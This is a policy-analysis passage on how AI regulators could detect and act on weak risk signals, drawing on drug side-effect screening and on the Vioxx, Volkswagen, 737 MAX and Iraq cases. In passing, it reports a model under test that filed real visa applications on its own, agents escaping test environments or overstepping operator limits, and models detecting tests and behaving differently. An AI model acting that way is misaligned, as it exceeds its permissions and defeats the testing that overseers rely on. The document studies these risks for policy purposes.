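Given these costs, the regulator should routinely send information requests to every large provider, without waiting for a signal. A halt is the most severe measure, and whether it is justified depends on whether the researcher's alert was independent.

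Less burdensome steps, such as ordering a test, also produce evidence about whether more burdensome ones, such as a halt, are justified. Suppose the regulator puts the probability that a model has the capability at 27% and orders a test that detects it in 80% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. A positive result is 16 times as likely if the model has the capability, so it raises the probability to 85%, well above the threshold for a halt. A negative result lowers the probability to 7%, which is still high enough that the regulator should keep the inquiry open.

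The thresholds fall as the possible harm grows. If a halt could avert harm worth 400 instead of 60, perhaps because the model could help someone design a virus, the threshold would drop from 40% to 9%. People will disagree more about how bad each outcome would be than about the arithmetic. Writing down these estimates before a crisis at least lets people argue about them calmly.

EU law describes in words the conditions for requesting information, evaluating a model and keeping it off the market. These conditions broadly follow the order of the table, but the law does not specify how probable the danger must be.

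The United States went almost directly to the last step in June 2026. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts how the government forced Anthropic on 12 June to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman blames a lack of standard processes and shared facts, which left the two sides inventing rules as they went. With a published scale of steps, both sides would have known what evidence a takedown required, whether or not this one was justified.

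### How drug regulators screen side effects

Medicines regulators routinely deal with weak signals. EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025 about medicines already on the market. One report proves little, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway, and the database does not show how many people took the drug without side effects.

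Screening software works around the missing number by using only the reports. It compares a drug's share of a given complaint with the share among other drugs. In this invented example, liver injury makes up 3% of the reports about drug X and 1% of the reports about all other drugs:

| | Liver injury | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

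The reporting odds ratio compares the odds in the two rows:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (30 × 99,000) / (970 × 1,000) ≈ 3.1

To allow for chance, analysts calculate a 95% range by dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)), which is about 1.45 here and gives a range of 2.1 to 4.4. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual conditions for a flag as at least three reports and a lower end above 1, both of which Drug X meets.

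A ratio of 3.1 describes what people report, so it doesn't show that the drug triples the risk of liver injury, and a newspaper story could raise it overnight. It also isn't a likelihood ratio, so a regulator can't multiply the odds in the earlier example by it. Cutroneo and colleagues treat screening as a first pass, after which experts read the individual cases and check whether the side effect is already known. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence*, this first check should be quick because its purpose is to discard weak flags, not to prove a cause.

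### How early the flags come, and how often they are right

Alvarez and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in EudraVigilance post-authorization data*, tested how much time screening could have saved. They took 405 medically important side effects that regulators had added to product information between September 2003 and March 2007, and applied the statistics retrospectively:

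- Screening would have flagged 217 of them (54%) before the usual methods did, by an average of 2.45 years.
- It would have flagged 79 later than the usual methods.
- It would have missed the other 109 (27%) during the study period.

The software also produced 1,561 flags that needed checking, or about seven for each side effect it caught early. The average warning of 2.45 years covers only the 217 successes and assumes that somebody would have followed up each flag promptly. Even so, more than two years' warning is well worth about seven checks. Alvarez and colleagues recommend using screening in addition to other methods, because it missed so much. It works best for rare conditions that are often caused by drugs, and less well for common illnesses such as heart attacks, which were the danger with the painkiller Vioxx.

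Other databases have had lower success rates. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) reports results from the World Health Organization's global database. From 2009 to 2013, analysts checked 1,592 flags on new drugs raised by disproportionate reporting alone, and 19 (1.2%) became signals worth a formal warning. In 2014 they switched to a score that also considered how complete and recent the reports were, how many countries they came from and whether they included a written account of the case. With this score, 6 of 194 flags (3.1%) became signals.

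That is some evidence for combining different kinds of information, but there were only six successes, and the team changed its working methods in the same year. The rates are lower than those Alvarez and colleagues found, partly because Caster and colleagues looked only at new drugs with few reports.

A flag becomes much more reliable with each check it passes. European Medicines Agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025, according to the agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 validated by agency staff and 27 by national regulators. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to new product information, and 21 were still under assessment.

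*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed drug safety signals that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had judged serious enough to publish. Physician's Weekly (2022) reports that 78% of the resolved signals led to regulatory action. But these actions don't prove that the drugs were to blame. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, published studies supported only about a third of them.

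### What would have to change for AI

An AI regulator could use the sequence of low-effort checks almost unchanged, but the statistics would need more work. EudraVigilance's public website covers 4,525 active substances, so no single drug has much effect on the comparison group. But a few models account for much of AI use, so a scandal about one can distort the comparisons for all of them.

Suppose 12 of 200 reports about model A concern break-ins, compared with 16 of 800 about all other models. The odds ratio is 3.1, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is 1.5, so the regulator flags model A. Then a rival's model breaks into a well-known company, and 60 people report it. Other models now have 76 break-in reports out of 860, and model A's odds ratio falls to 0.7. The regulator drops the flag although model A has not changed. It could avoid this by counting each event once, however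 many people report it, and by comparing a model with its own predecessors as well as its rivals.

The reporting odds ratio doesn't need a count of uses, but the next step does. If break-in reports about a model double, the regulator has to know whether its use has also doubled. One "use" may be a question about a recipe or an agent running for a week, so a count of users or conversations would be a poor measure of use. Providers could supply monthly totals for broad types of work, such as hours of agent activity with internet access. Figures from routing services would offer a rough outside check.

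Fast model turnover is harder to deal with. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than five months after it announced Mythos Preview. If a warning took as long to emerge as it does for many drugs, few people would still be using the model it concerned. Regulators could pool reports across versions of the same model to collect enough sooner, but this could hide an ability that appeared only in the latest version. They would also have to look at the reports on that version alone.

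Doctors usually know which drug a patient took, but Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it. Reports without a model's name can't go into the table.

Some events are so serious that a regulator shouldn't wait for three reports before looking into them. Drug regulators keep lists of designated medical events, which are rare, serious conditions that, when they occur, are often caused by a drug, and pay particular attention to reports of these events. An AI regulator could make a similar list, including events such as an agent escaping its test environment or a model giving a novice correct instructions for making a pathogen. Staff would review every report of a listed event, even if it was the only one.

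### Who would bring the signals together?

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents that had reached several unconnected authorities. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two. In one, a model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but it found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The other, in July, involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic detected only in late September. Neither authority had an obvious reason to contact the other or to suspect an AI.

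The American government has started building channels for such incidents. According to Hoefer, three federal agencies published voluntary practices in October that cover near misses as well as "control incidents", in which an agent significantly oversteps its operator's limits without instruction. A White House task force is designing a separate process for companies to report breaches. Both rely mainly on information from developers, so they do little to combine a company's account with evidence from other sources.

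In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, calls for an AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from AI companies would join senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models. The council would write a classified assessment of the most plausible dangers, the evidence for and against each, and what to do. It would go to one senior White House official, who would have the authority to order government tests or convene an emergency response.

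The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *After Mythos* would give the job of combining signals to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, working with CAISI. An intelligence office can handle secrets and may know what foreign groups are trying to do with AI, but it is a less natural place for an academic or a hospital to send a report. The weekly council has a clearer link to action, since someone must answer for what happens next.

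Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted a body outside both government and industry. They modeled it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. They also saw a role for institutions that turn incident reports, usage data and other signals into triggers for review, much as the thresholds above would.

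Unlike the proposed coordinator for capability reports, such a body would weigh those reports together with incidents, benchmark trends and usage data. Few countries seem close to having one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information about 24 countries and found that about two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for identifying risk signals, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

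The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, warns that treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one thing may produce a system too broad to act on. A pooling body could separate them by reviewing most signals weekly and keeping another channel for emergencies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests adapting CRITIC, an American system created in 1959 for urgent national security messages. CRITIC delivers a message to all its recipients at once and overrides less urgent traffic, so a warning does not have to pass through several managers first.

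The pooling body's independence from politics also matters. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI's staff answered to the White House, that the centre had no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. If a pooling body were in the same position, outsiders could not tell whether it had found nothing or had found something inconvenient.

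### Alarm fatigue, leaks and planted tips

With a 5% threshold, a regulator will open many inquiries that find nothing. If inquiries had, on average, a 10% chance of finding something when they were opened, nine in ten would find nothing, and staff might stop taking new ones seriously. Each extra inquiry also takes people away from the others. If that made a false alarm three times as harmful, the threshold would rise from 5% to 13%.

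Drug regulators also have to decide when weak signals justify an inquiry. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* describes European research which concluded that the threshold for flagging a signal can depend on the balance between early warning, the number of flags and the staff available to check them. An AI regulator could set its threshold the same way and record what share of inquiries at each level of evidence found something real. After a few years, it would have better estimates of those shares than its initial guesses.

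Leaks are a more serious objection, since the pool would contain unrepaired software flaws and details of unreleased models. Companies would also worry about lawsuits and prosecution. Hoefer points out that a candid report on what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Companies might be more open if a neutral third party removed their names before passing reports to the regulator. The regulator would then see that agents were escaping from test environments more often, but not whose agents they were. It would have enough evidence to warn hospitals, but not to open an inquiry into a particular model. As a compromise, the third party could remove names from reports of near misses and keep them in reports of incidents that affected outsiders.

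Companies already share some of this information with each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is unclear how much they use it. The agreement suggests that fear of competitors does not always prevent sharing, but a regulator outside the agreement gains nothing from it.

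A company that wanted to delay a rival's release could also try to manipulate the pool of signals by briefing a journalist, funding a critical researcher and encouraging a customer to complain. If the regulator treated these as three independent signals with a ratio of 4 each, it would multiply the odds by 64 and raise a 2% chance to 57%. If it recognised their common origin and counted them as one signal, it would multiply the odds by 4 and reach 8%. Under the thresholds above, 8% would still justify an inquiry, but not an ordered evaluation or a halt.

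The pool should record who first observed each fact, who passed it on and who paid for the work, and count a second source only if it has no connection to the first. The weekly council needs the same caution because company leaders would sit beside officials and discuss their rivals' models. The leaders could present their evidence and answer questions, then leave before the officials decide what to do.

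## Why did regulators learn late about Vioxx, Volkswagen, the 737 MAX and Iraq?

Regulators of medicines, cars, aircraft and nuclear material also rely on what companies and governments tell them, and have done so for much longer than AI regulators. In each of the four cases below, they responded late to a serious hazard. Court documents, official inquiries and later research show who held the decisive fact, when the first outside warning came and how long the regulator took to act. Missing information explains only part of the delay. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, had the most important evidence about the painkiller Vioxx for more than four years before the drug left the market.

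### Vioxx: a warning in the company's own trial

In May 1999, the American company Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller whose main attraction was that it was gentler on the stomach than older ones. To demonstrate this, Merck ran the VIGOR trial, which gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach problems but 20 heart attacks, compared with 4 among those on naproxen.

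VIGOR had no placebo group, so the result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

Senator Grassley (2004) set out the dates at a Senate hearing. Merck finished the trial in March 2000 and gave the findings to the FDA in June. The FDA held an advisory meeting in February 2001, but the label on Vioxx did not change until 11 April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the findings. Merck marketed the drug aggressively during that time.

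The FDA knew more about Vioxx's risks than doctors who read the published trial. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, reported that the trial article in their journal had left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. At least two of the article's authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Merck replied that they happened after a preset cut-off date. The FDA received the full figures in August 2000 and published them in February 2001, which is how the journal's editors first learned of the missing cases.

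Outsiders could then do their own analysis. In August 2001 three American cardiologists published a review that used the FDA's figures and questioned the safety of Vioxx and similar drugs. But Vioxx stayed on the market until Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after another of the company's trials found more heart attacks and strokes among patients on the drug than among those on a placebo.

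### The death count that Merck kept back

Merck withheld some evidence from the FDA. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents from lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew about deaths in two trials of Vioxx for Alzheimer's disease and milder memory problems.

In April 2001 a Merck statistician counted deaths among everyone who had joined the Vioxx trials, including those who had stopped taking their pills. There were 34 deaths among the 1,069 patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among the 1,078 assigned to placebo, roughly a threefold difference in risk. In July Merck sent the FDA a report with 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. The report apparently left out many deaths that occurred after patients stopped treatment.

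The choice of method matters because a harmful drug can make people stop taking it. If a patient stops taking a drug because of chest pain and dies of a heart attack a month later, a count limited to people on treatment may leave out the death. A company can therefore make a risk look smaller without falsifying data.

Even the smaller difference worried the FDA. In December 2001 it asked Merck whether the trials' safety monitoring board knew about the excess deaths. Merck answered that the trial still under way had no such board, and that the differences were probably due to chance. The FDA received the fuller data only in 2003, without a detailed analysis. The trial continued for about two years after the internal count, during which another 20 patients in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group died.

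Kronmal had worked for a lawyer who was suing Merck, which is a reason to treat the paper's criticism of the company with some care. The death counts are harder to dispute because they come from Merck's own memorandum and its submissions to the FDA.

### What the FDA could have worked out

The FDA could have learned more by pooling trials. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) combined 18 randomised trials in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on Vioxx was 2.3 times as high as in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3), so chance was an unlikely explanation. The paper also reviewed 11 studies of naproxen and estimated that it reduced heart attacks by about 14%, far less than the 80% required by Merck's explanation that naproxen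 had a protective effect.

The pooled result did not independently confirm VIGOR's, because VIGOR supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks. In trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo, the combined excess of deaths, heart attacks and similar events did not become statistically significant until June 2001. Most of the naproxen studies came out in 2002 or later. The FDA could not have been certain in 2000, but it had good reason to demand a trial designed to settle the question.

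Patient records provided evidence that did not depend on Merck. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, studied members of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group in California. They found 8,143 people who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death between 1999 and 2001, matched them with similar members who had not, and compared the painkillers each group was taking.

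The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high with Vioxx as with celecoxib, its main competitor. At high doses they were 3.58 times as high, but that figure rests on only ten heart patients taking a high dose, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.3 to 10.1. The last records used were from December 2001, but the FDA's own scientist did not have the main results until August 2004.

British records might have revealed the risk from Vioxx sooner. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) repeated their analysis using data from only the first one, two, three, four and five years of sales. One method compared Vioxx use in patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with use in patients who had not, and detected the risk after three years. Another compared each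 patient's use just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months. It found a clear association after two years, in May 2001, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug.

The two-year result may be partly an artefact. More people take a new drug each month after its launch, so a patient is more likely to be taking it in the later period even if it does no harm. The estimated ratio was 3.9 after two years and fell to 1.8 with all the data. The researchers also knew which drug and which illness to examine. A regulator in 2001 would have had to pick Vioxx out of many new drugs, although VIGOR had already given a reason to suspect it.

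### A dispute inside the FDA

David Graham, who led the Kaiser study, worked in the FDA's drug safety office. He concluded that doctors should not prescribe high doses of Vioxx. According to *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004), managers pressed him to change that conclusion before he presented it at a conference, and one argued that he should change it because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against high doses. Graham also testified that a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting eight days before the withdrawal.

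He blamed the FDA's structure. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, so acting meant admitting that its approval might have been a mistake. The safety office could only try to persuade the approving office to act. He also objected that the FDA in effect treated a drug as safe until somebody showed with 95% certainty that it was not.

Graham was a party to this dispute, and the FDA maintained that the 2002 label reflected everything known at the time. His highest estimates of the harm, 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, come from applying the risks found in two trials to the whole country. His own study implied nearly 28,000. But his complaint about the standard of proof is sound. Waiting for 95% certainty makes sense only if acting on a false alarm would do 19 times as much damage as acting on a real one would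 prevent, but alternatives to Vioxx were already on sale.

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system for finding drug risks in health records. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008 and the full system in February 2016, more than 11 years after Vioxx left the market. Insurers and other partners keep their own records in a common format and run the FDA's queries on them, so the agency does not have to collect the records itself. The Sentinel Initiative reports that its pilot covered 100 million people by 2011 and that new tools in 2012 let partners answer routine queries within weeks. Health records are particularly useful for common illnesses like heart attacks, which screening side-effect reports tends to miss.

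### Volkswagen: clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

Car regulators used to measure exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and the driver following a fixed pattern of speeds. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected this test from signs such as the steering wheel's position. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

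The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, helped catch Volkswagen by accident. It expected diesels built for America's strict emissions rules to be clean, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

The university published its results in May 2014. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory. A BMW generally met the limit on the road, which made the finding much stronger because it showed that the equipment worked and that a diesel could comply in real traffic.

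California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. California tested repaired cars the next spring and found that they still polluted too much. The two regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained why. Volkswagen admitted the deception on 3 September 2015, and the EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September.

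The regulators first heard from outsiders almost 16 months before Volkswagen confessed. They spent most of that time checking the company's excuses. Their threat to withhold approval was probably decisive, because it made each further month of denial expensive for Volkswagen.

### What European officials had seen earlier

European officials had similar evidence before the Americans did. In 2011 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published road measurements in which diesel cars emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. In 2013 the Centre warned that a car's electronics could detect a laboratory test. EU law already prohibited devices that switch off pollution controls without a valid reason.

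The European Parliament's committee of inquiry concluded in 2017 that neither the Commission nor national authorities had looked for defeat devices. Officials knew that the European test was undemanding, with slow acceleration and few high speeds, and this seemed to explain why cars polluted more on the road than in the test. The explanation was partly true, which made it a convincing reason to look no further. Responsibility was also split between the Commission, which wrote the rules, and national authorities, which approved the cars. A manufacturer could choose which country's authority to use.

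Within a week of its notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests they could not predict. The EU had been developing road tests since 2011 and made them binding for new models in September 2017, at first allowing emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Since September 2020, another law has let the Commission test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

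### The 737 MAX: checks the regulator left to Boeing

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, it added MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board, 189 people on the first flight and 157 on the second.

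The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. According to the transport department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016.

Boeing changed MCAS during that process. The first design could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in rare high-speed conditions. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let it act on a single sensor's reading. The inspector general reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they were unaware of it. Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the change.

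The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in October 2019 that Boeing had described MCAS in fragments across several documents and had not assessed it as one complete function. The FAA knew too little about the system to judge it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA.

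The House of Representatives' transport committee found a more direct warning in Boeing's files. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the outcome "catastrophic". Certification guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result but did not tell the FAA.

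### Between the two crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had a warning. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. In December its staff estimated that, without a software fix, the worldwide fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over some 45 years in service, an average of one every three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a second 737 MAX crashed 132 days after the first.

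China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA, which had said it would act on data, waited until 13 March, when satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site showed similarities between the two flights. Foreign regulators had no better evidence but set a lower threshold for action.

A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. It limits what the FAA may delegate until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It also gives the FAA a say in who may act on its behalf inside the company, and protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

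### Iraq: inspectors who checked only what Iraq declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Before 1991 its inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, counted the material that Iraq had declared and reported that it was all there. Iraq had been secretly working since the early 1980s on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, at undeclared sites and in parts of Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

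The inspectors' conclusion about the declared material was broadly correct. But the agreement with Iraq was designed to detect missing material, and inspectors did not know what was in the buildings they had not entered. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never requested one at an undeclared site.

Some of Iraq's purchases were warnings. In March 1990, for example, British customs officers at Heathrow stopped an Iraq-bound shipment of electrical parts suited to nuclear detonators. The seizure showed what Iraq wanted to build but not where to inspect, and the IAEA had no regular way to use such information.

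In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors new powers to enter any site in the country. They began work in May, and intelligence from a defector and satellites helped them find the enrichment equipment. On 28 June, an IAEA team photographed a convoy carrying large enrichment machines out of a military site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July, about nine years after it began.

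### What the Additional Protocol added

In May 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information about a country's nuclear activities. A country that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, nuclear research that doesn't involve nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and send the samples to laboratories that detect microscopic particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away. The IAEA also compares each declaration with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments.

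Some of these methods were useful before the protocol existed. In 1992 samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The next year the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed, and North Korea refused. The refusal was useful evidence, but the IAEA could not enter the sites. The protocol has a similar limit because countries choose whether to accept it. More than 140 have done so, but Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

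Outside information can also be false. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The IAEA's inspectors found no evidence of this, and reported that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. Inspectors need outside tips to know where to look, and enough access and expertise to recognise false ones.

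### Comparing the failures

| Case | Type of failure | Who held the decisive fact | First outside signal | Regulator's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Data withheld, and a slow response to data received | Merck; the FDA had VIGOR from June 2000 | Cardiologists' review, August 2001 | New label, April 2002; Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 | 22 months from VIGOR to the label; 51 to the withdrawal |
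| Volkswagen in the US | Test gamed | Volkswagen | Road measurements, May 2014 | Notice of violation, September 2015 | 16 months |
| 737 MAX | Judgement delegated | Boeing | Lion Air crash, October 2018 | Grounding, March 2019 | 135 days |
| Iraq | Search limited to what was declared | Iraqi government | Seizure at Heathrow, March 1990 | Inspections of undeclared sites, from May 1991 | About 14 months |

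The delays are counted from different kinds of events, so they can't be used to rank the regulators. The FDA's is counted from a trial report, and the FAA's from a crash that killed 189 people. The 737 MAX delay would be more than six years if it were counted from Boeing's simulator session in 2012.

Most of the early warnings had a possible innocent explanation. In the Vioxx case, the comparison drug, naproxen, might have protected the heart. Volkswagen's diesels might have looked clean in the laboratory because the test was undemanding, and better-prepared pilots might have saved the Lion Air 737 MAX. Each explanation was plausible, and accepting it let the regulator avoid an expensive decision. Regulators could have tested each one sooner, which in Volkswagen's case took three cars and some portable equipment.

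More information would not have been enough in every case. The IAEA needed permission to inspect other sites, and Sentinel's records would not have helped if the FDA's managers had dismissed the results as they dismissed Graham's. Reform was also slow. It took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on the Additional Protocol, and more than 11 years after Vioxx was withdrawn to launch the full Sentinel system. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

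### How far AI resembles these cases

An AI provider can mislead a regulator with accurate figures, as Merck did with its death counts, by giving a model too few tokens in a hacking test and reporting the low score. But a regulator with access to the model can rerun the test with more tokens, which may take days. The FDA had no such quick check, because repeating VIGOR would have taken more than a year.

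Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested, and some AI models can also detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception into the car, but a model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. The company would then have nothing to confess, and threatening to withhold approval wouldn't produce an explanation. Testing under ordinary conditions is still a good remedy. The West Virginia engineers could do it because they could obtain an ordinary Volkswagen, but a regulator cannot obtain a model that exists only inside the company.

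With the 737 MAX, the FAA let Boeing make judgements that the FAA had the legal power to make itself. Most AI regulators have never had that power, so they start from the company's judgement. The closest parallel with AI is that Boeing changed MCAS after early reviews, just as AI companies keep training models and adding tools after an assessment. A regulator should ask what has changed since the last test, and make sure the answer reaches everyone who relied on that test. Regulators should still accept some help from companies, which have much of the expertise. Bommasani and colleagues base their "trust but verify" approach partly on the history of consumer products and energy.

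Iraq is the case most like internal deployment, because a regulator can inspect every model on its list and still miss a dangerous one that isn't listed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA and argues that the supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear-related goods under international export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

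Belfield also describes a possible counterpart to the IAEA's samples, in which an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

The comparison with nuclear inspections depends on AI continuing to need so much computation, as Belfield acknowledges. It also applies much better to training than to use, because copying a finished model leaves nothing like uranium particles for an inspector to collect. A company is easier to compel than a sovereign state, though, because a government can fine it, search its offices and question its staff without first winning a war.

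### What four late cases cannot show

These cases are famous because the regulators were late, so we can't use them to estimate how often regulators are late. If regulators faced 1,000 serious hazards and were late for 40 of them, anyone who picked four well-known failures would find that the regulator was late every time. They would find the same if regulators had been late for 400.

These cases can't show how much each weakness contributes to delay. The FAA also delegated work on many aircraft that went on to fly safely. To measure the effect of delegation, a researcher would have to compare aircraft that had more and less of it, including aircraft that never crashed. Hindsight biases the evidence too, because the one simulator session that mattered is easy to find once investigators have explained the crash.

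Some regulators have acted in time even though they depended on companies in the same way. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. While the firm was still trying to satisfy her, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it never went on general sale in the United States.

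A fairer comparison would include every confirmed hazard in a field, even those that regulators handled quickly, and record when each was first noticed and when regulators acted. Medicine comes closest to having such a record. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious side effects that earlier trials missed, but it does not show how long regulators took to act.

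Cases where two regulators faced the same hazard are more informative. Rezulin, a diabetes drug that could cause fatal liver failure, left the British market in December 1997 and the American market in March 2000. Graham testified that the FDA had relied in the meantime on safety measures that did not work. Both countries had evidence of the danger by the end of 1997, so most of the 27-month gap must come from how each responded.

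## How can one tell that a regulator relies too much on the firms it oversees?

A regulator relies too much on a company when a false or missing statement from the company would change the regulator's decision and nothing else would reveal the error. Using the company's data doesn't by itself prove that a regulator is failing. Frances Kelsey relied on the manufacturer's data when she kept thalidomide off the American market, just as the FDA relied on Merck's data while Vioxx stayed on sale.

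### Information capture

Traditional accounts of regulatory capture describe industries winning officials over with political contributions or the promise of a job. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) describes another route, information capture, which she defines as using excessive information, and the burden of dealing with it, to gain control over regulatory decisions.

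An American agency that writes a rule must consider every comment it receives, and the law sets no limit on how much a company may send. A company with enough engineers and lawyers can keep sending technical detail for years. Groups with less money fall behind and drop out, which leaves nobody to challenge the company's claims. Wagner cites a preliminary study of federal rules on toxic air pollutants, which found that the EPA recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups before publishing each proposal.

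A regulator can come to rely too much on the firms it oversees without anyone being corrupt. Wagner argues that this affects even officials who are determined to resist industry pressure, and that it can happen when companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

Wagner's idea of information capture extends to AI regulators, even though they more often have too little information than too much, because she counts secrecy among the things that make information hard for others to get or use. For AI, information capture can mean that a regulator loses its independent judgement because the firms it oversees supply or shape most of what it knows.

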